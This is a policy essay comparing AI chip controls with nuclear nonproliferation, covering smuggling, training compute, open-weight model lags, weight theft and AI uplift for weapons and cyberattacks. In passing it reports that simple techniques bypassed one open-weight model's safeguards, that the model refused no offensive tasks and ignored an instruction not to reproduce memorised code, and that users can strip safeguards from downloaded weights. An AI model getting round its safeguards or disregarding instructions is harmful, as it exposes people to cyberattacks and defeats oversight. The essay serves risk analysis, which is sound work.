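If each ran at roughly 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, 750 chips would take just over two years to train GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. At that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and together they perform 3 × 10¹⁷. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4's training, which would take the 750 chips about 67 million seconds.

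Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is commonly estimated to have taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many. The same 750 chips would need about 50 years. The table repeats the calculation for some of the quantities in Epoch AI's report, assuming one developer had all the chips in one place.

| H100-equivalents | Time to train at GPT-4's scale | Time to train at Grok 4's scale |
|---|---|---|
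| 750 (the limit in the rule) | 2 years | 50 years |
| 10,000 (one alleged diversion) | 58 days | 4 years |
| 111,000 (missing from Megaspeed) | 5 days | 130 days |
| 660,000 (median estimate of all smuggling) | 21 hours | 22 days |

A real project would take longer than these times, which cover only the final training run. A developer also needs compute for experiments and failed attempts, and large clusters waste some of their capacity. Even so, the figures differ so much that it is fairly safe to conclude that a few hundred leaked chips cannot produce a frontier model, though a single very large diversion might.

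One significant quantity of fissile material may be enough for a bomb, and Bunn and Wier estimated that the world had enough for over 200,000 bombs. A thief would therefore need about one part in 200,000 of the world's stock. To train a model at Grok 4's scale in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 H100-equivalents, which is about one part in 150 of the 22 million or so that existed at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. As a share of the world's stock, a leak of chips large enough to train such a model would have to be more than a thousand times larger than a leak of fissile material large enough for a bomb.

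Governments that want to keep clandestine groups from training frontier models can thus tolerate losses that would be disastrous in nuclear security. But the smuggling to China was large even by this standard, at about 3 per cent of the world's compute, or more than four times what the 100-day run would take. China's leading developers gained less from it than this suggests only because many buyers shared the compute.

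Cost separates the two cases in a similar way. Epoch AI's records imply a normal price of about $25,000 for an H100, and smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times as much. At smuggled prices, 750 chips would cost between $28 million and $38 million. Aum Shinrikyo reportedly spent about $30 million on sarin, so a rich clandestine group could afford them. The 145,000 chips needed for a 100-day run would cost $3.6 billion even at the normal price, several times what the cult reportedly owned.

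A group with few centrifuges can make up for the shortage by running them for longer, because enriched uranium stays useful. On Albright and Hinderstein's figures, the 500 centrifuges that Khan sold Iran would have needed about four years to make enough for a bomb, but the material would have been as useful as if a large plant had made it in a week. Running a few AI chips for longer works less well, because a model stays at the frontier for only a short time. McGuire says the compute in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that continues, the largest runs will have grown about 18-fold by the time 750 chips finish a run at GPT-4's scale.

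But a group that wants a model with a fixed level of ability gains from waiting, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level, even as the frontier moves further away. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year. After five years, the same 750 chips could finish the 50-year job in less than two years. A limit on chips that keeps a group from ever training a frontier model may therefore only delay it from training a model as capable as Grok 4. The limit would not cause even that delay if the group could copy an equally capable model that somebody else had trained.

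### Companies and clandestine groups

Only governments have built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies train most of the important AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. These figures are old, and few of the 51 were frontier models. Belfield thinks that only five to ten companies in the world can train those. He expected the cost to rise from billions of dollars to tens of billions, which would exclude academic groups and start-ups too, as long as developers keep improving their models by using more compute.

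So a shortage of chips would separate large organisations that can work in the open from those that have to hide, rather than states from everyone else, as the nuclear record might suggest. The big AI companies have much of what state backing gave the nuclear programmes: billions of dollars, secure sites, legal protection for their property, and the ability to keep thousands of specialists for years. Most governments have no frontier model of their own, so a few companies are ahead of them in this respect.

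However, the difficulty of hiding a data centre, rather than of getting chips, might be what keeps clandestine groups out. A group that acquired 145,000 chips would still have to house and power them, and hire people to run them, without anybody noticing. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 might draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for very large ones, but 750 chips fit into fewer than 100 ordinary servers, which could stand in an unremarkable building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also cautions that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

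Better tracking could make it harder to gather chips in secret. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but the software is optional for customers, and Nvidia has opposed a bill that would make it compulsory. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips through the hardware and the systems around it, and found that those most useful for enforcing a treaty were the least developed. Meters built into the chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread. Ansari fears that chip production may have spread to more manufacturers by then. He does not think the devices have to be unbreakable, as long as they reveal tampering, which the IAEA also relies on.

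A government can find and punish a company that works in the open. For example, Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and in November 2026 the United States put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. Belfield would also use dependence on imported chips to win cooperation. Under his proposed agreement, only countries with an approved system for regulating frontier AI could import the best chips, much as the NPT offers civil nuclear technology to states that accept safeguards.

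China would have little reason to join if it expected the agreement to preserve an American lead. Hatz cites research that treats the Baruch Plan as a warning. The plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to keep the United States ahead. Sastry and colleagues observe that export controls give other countries a reason to build a chip industry that does not depend on American technology. If China succeeds, the United States and its allies will be able to keep advanced chips from a third party only if China also refuses to supply it. China might agree to refuse terrorists, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but getting it to refuse states such as Iran or North Korea would be much harder, because it may want to supply them.

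## The case that copied and rented models would let non-state groups through

A clandestine group that cannot gather enough chips to train a frontier model could use one that somebody else has trained. It could download an open-weight model, pay for access to one that a company runs, or steal the weights. The developer would already have done the training, so the group would need chips only for inference. On this view, limits on chips do little to stop a group from copying a model that it could not train itself.

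Copied weights are the finished product, unlike the weapon files on the Tinners' computers. Governments refused to give armed groups a bomb, but many AI developers let anyone download their models.

### What it takes to run a copied model

A model's weights are made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run at a useful speed, though, the model has to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 chip has 80 GB, so the model needs at least 13 of them. That would leave only 40 GB for the text the model is working on, so two standard servers with eight chips each are more realistic. At the normal price of about $25,000 per chip, those 16 chips would cost about $400,000.

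Some open-weight models are larger. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the three-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 38 chips, which would cost just under $1 million. Using two bytes would double these figures, but one seems to be enough. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the one-byte version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai and reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

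CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on cloud servers, so a group would not have to own any chips. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute would hardly affect a customer renting sixteen H100s. That is about 2 per cent of the rule's 750-chip limit, and the limit applies only to customers with ties to the listed countries.

Using a model can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attempt long simulated cyberattacks that each used up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the cost of a full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. Comparable closed models cost about $85 per run. The $2,000 that al-Qaeda had apparently set aside for research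 on weapons of mass destruction would pay for more than 40 of the GLM-5.2 runs.

A company that rents out access to a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards and ban customers. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody is watching. A group that fears the police may therefore find a weaker model on its own servers more useful than a stronger one that it rents.

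Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests governments should control inference as well as chips, by restricting who may use a model, for what and at what scale. That could work for models that companies host. For downloaded weights, governments would have to rely on the cloud providers that rent out the chips, and a customer who wants 16 chips looks like thousands of ordinary businesses.

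### How far open-weight models are behind

Downloading helps a group only if the available models are good enough for its purpose. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in a finding dated 29 May 2026, reports that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a gap of three months.

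Government testers' results vary more. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks, it judged GLM-5.2 about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI, which tested both Chinese models only on cyber tasks, found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

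Z.ai launched a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry compares it with closed models from half a year earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

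| Assessment | Open-weight model | Type of ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
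| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of school mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. On an unpublished software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80. Some public tests are now so easy that stronger and weaker models score about the same, and public questions may have been in a model's training data. Estimates based on public tests may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

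Not every leading open-weight model is good at cyberattacks either. In a joint British and American assessment, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Even so, all these estimates are under a year, as was the gap of six to ten months that AISI had measured for models released in 2025. The gap could change, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But a delay of months, or even of two or three years, is much shorter than the eight decades since the first nuclear bomb, in which no non-state group is known to have obtained one.

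### The end of the American control on weights

The United States briefly restricted the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 would have been over that threshold and OpenAI's GPT-5 under it.

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the control left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The drafters presumably saw little point in restricting a closed model when foreign buyers could download a better one. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

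BIS's rule restricting rented compute also repealed the 2025 rule, effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal removed a possible reason for companies to guard their weights, because the 2025 rule would have let them store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions. It did not immediately make any model available, because the government had never enforced that rule.

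China may be moving in the other direction. The Indian Express reports that it has drafted export controls, still open for comment, that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. If the final version covered general-purpose models that are good at hacking, it could affect non-state groups more than the American repeal does, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

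### Theft and distillation

A group that wanted a closed model could try to steal the weights. It would probably have to break into a well-defended company or recruit an employee, and several governments would be better at both. But a government that stole a model could pass it on and still have its own copy, which is not true of uranium. The owner might also never notice the theft, since the original stays in place.

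Weights can also leak through people who are authorized to have them. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its model LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Meta could not recover every copy, just as the IAEA could not recover the Khan network's files from holders it did not know about. The leak is evidence that files are hard to contain, but we can infer little from it about how much damage a stolen frontier model would do, because LLaMA was far less capable than today's models.

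Developers can also obtain some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. They don't need the original weights, and they avoid some of the expense of finding out what works. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, because text written by popular models is common on the internet and ends up in other developers' training data.

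Distillation still takes a lot of compute and expertise, so it is mainly a method for companies. A clandestine group benefits when one of those companies publishes the distilled model.

### If the compute needed keeps falling

A group could also wait until training takes little enough compute to do itself. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy 750 H100s for just over two years. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability sixfold every year, training would need 216 times less compute after three years (6 × 6 × 6), and the same chips could finish in about four days.

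The answer depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Total fall after three years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 96 days |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 29 days |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4 days |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 19 hours |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed to reach a given score is falling, and different pairs of models in Epoch AI's data give very different rates. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December, have nearly the same score, and the later model used about an eighth less compute. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores about the same as Grok 4, from July 2025, and used roughly 86 times less compute. If that were the general trend, the requirement would fall more than 3,000-fold a year, which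 is not believable.

Repeating Grok 4's training run on 750 H100s would take about 50 years, while repeating Kimi K2.5's would take only about seven months. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and Moonshot may have learned from models that others had trained. Still, a later developer can need far less compute to match a model than the original developer used.

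A small developer may also gain less, because some improvements in method save a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. A rate measured on the largest models could therefore overstate the gains for a group with a few hundred chips. Such a group would also have to know the new methods, some of which companies keep secret, and use compute for experiments before the final run.

A group has little reason to go to this trouble now. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is free to download and scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The fall in the compute needed for training would matter much more if governments persuaded developers to stop publishing weights, because that restriction would work only until a group could train a comparable model itself.

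The amount of material needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Better centrifuges have made enrichment easier for states, but the significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is still 25 kg of uranium-235, so a thief who had a tenth of that 20 years ago is no closer to a bomb today.

### What a model adds in the laboratory

Sceptics reply that a group with a model still lacks most of what it needs to cause mass harm. A model cannot supply fissile material, so the group would be in much the same position as Libya was with its weapon documents. Materials for biological and chemical weapons are easier to obtain, so the argument there depends more on whether a model's advice can replace practical skill.

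The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026. Researchers asked 153 novices to carry out biology laboratory tasks, giving some the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

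This is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people in either group finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about people with some training, such as the science graduates Aum Shinrikyo recruited, who might know enough to use good advice and spot bad advice.

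Models have since improved, including those anyone can download. Epoch AI gives 147 points to o3, one of OpenAI's leading models in mid-2025, and 152 to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. The trial therefore tested AI about as capable as what became free to download within the following year. No comparable trial has yet tested the closed models of 2026.

Tests of which questions a model will answer cannot fill that gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct or whether anybody could act on them in a laboratory.

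A model running on a group's own servers might also help by reducing the number of specialists the group has to trust, any of whom may talk to the police. Mueller lists 20 steps in a nuclear plot and assumes that each has an even chance of success. Removing three steps would make success eight times as likely, but the chance would still be only about one in 131,000, because the group would still have to obtain the material and build the weapon. Needing fewer people could matter far more in a project with fewer steps and no physical materials.

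### Cyberattacks, where software may be enough

A cyberattack is such a project. The attacker needs a computer, a connection and knowledge of the target, and a capable model can do much of the technical work.

In December 2026 AISI reported a test on a simulated company network it had built with a security firm and hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. Nobody had planted a route for them to find, and they received only a goal. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

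The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the question that matters most for non-state groups.

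The available open-weight models are weaker than this. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. It refused none of the offensive tasks. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

Memorisation may also have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. The Straits Times reported that, in separate tests, Irregular found the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to. A model that relies on remembered code could still endanger organisations that have not fixed known flaws, but it may be much less able to find new ones.

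If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's performance in the first half of 2027. A group could then run it privately, without the safeguards that AISI had to ask OpenAI to remove. The group would have a serious tool for cyberattacks, but would still have to choose targets, avoid the police and turn network access into money or damage. Criminal gangs already do this, so the organisational barrier is lower than in a nuclear plot. The harm from a cyberattack is also usually smaller and easier to repair than the harm from a nuclear explosion, though an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

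### Keeping the strongest models back

Companies can delay this by not releasing their strongest models to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because it could build cyberattacks, and gave it to selected organisations that defend software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) says that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

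By their account, the head start lasted about five months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese open-weight models are dangerous. But AISI and CAISI also found that GLM-5.3's predecessor offered little resistance to cyber tasks, so the claim about weak safeguards is plausible. The finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos is less certain, because GLM-5.3 is further behind in Barry's comparison.

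Withholding a model resembles guarding fissile material, because the owner keeps the finished product from others, but the protection lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model. A careless government may lose some uranium to thieves, but the theft supplies one group with a limited amount, whereas a published model is available to everyone permanently. The protection therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to train such a model.

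There are still few of those companies, so governments can put pressure on them. A developer can also try to leave dangerous skills out of a model before publishing it. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. The filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Even if they are right, the filtered model is better at hacking than its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the spread of hacking skills but did not stop it.

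### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with late-2026 models, including downloaded ones without safeguards, and enough participants to detect a doubling in the success rate. They could also include people with a year or two of laboratory training. If those people did no better with a model than with the internet, the sceptics would have a much stronger case that practical skill keeps groups out. A large improvement would mean that publishing model weights weakens that barrier.

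For cyberattacks, AISI could measure what it left out of its December test by having small teams of moderately skilled people, some with a model and some without, attack a network that human defenders are watching. It could also test each new open-weight model on the same hardened network. If one succeeds by mid-2027, that would suggest that withholding a frontier model gives defenders only months, even after the large gains of 2026. If they all fail until 2028 or later, that would suggest that a lack of chips, or of something else that only the richest companies have, is holding back the developers who publish their models.

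Records from real attacks would be better evidence than any test. If investigators seized a group's servers and found that its members had used a downloaded model to do work they could not have done themselves, the claim that open-weight models offer a way around chip controls would no longer rest on simulations. A lack of such findings would be harder to interpret, since a group that runs its own copy leaves no record with the developer.
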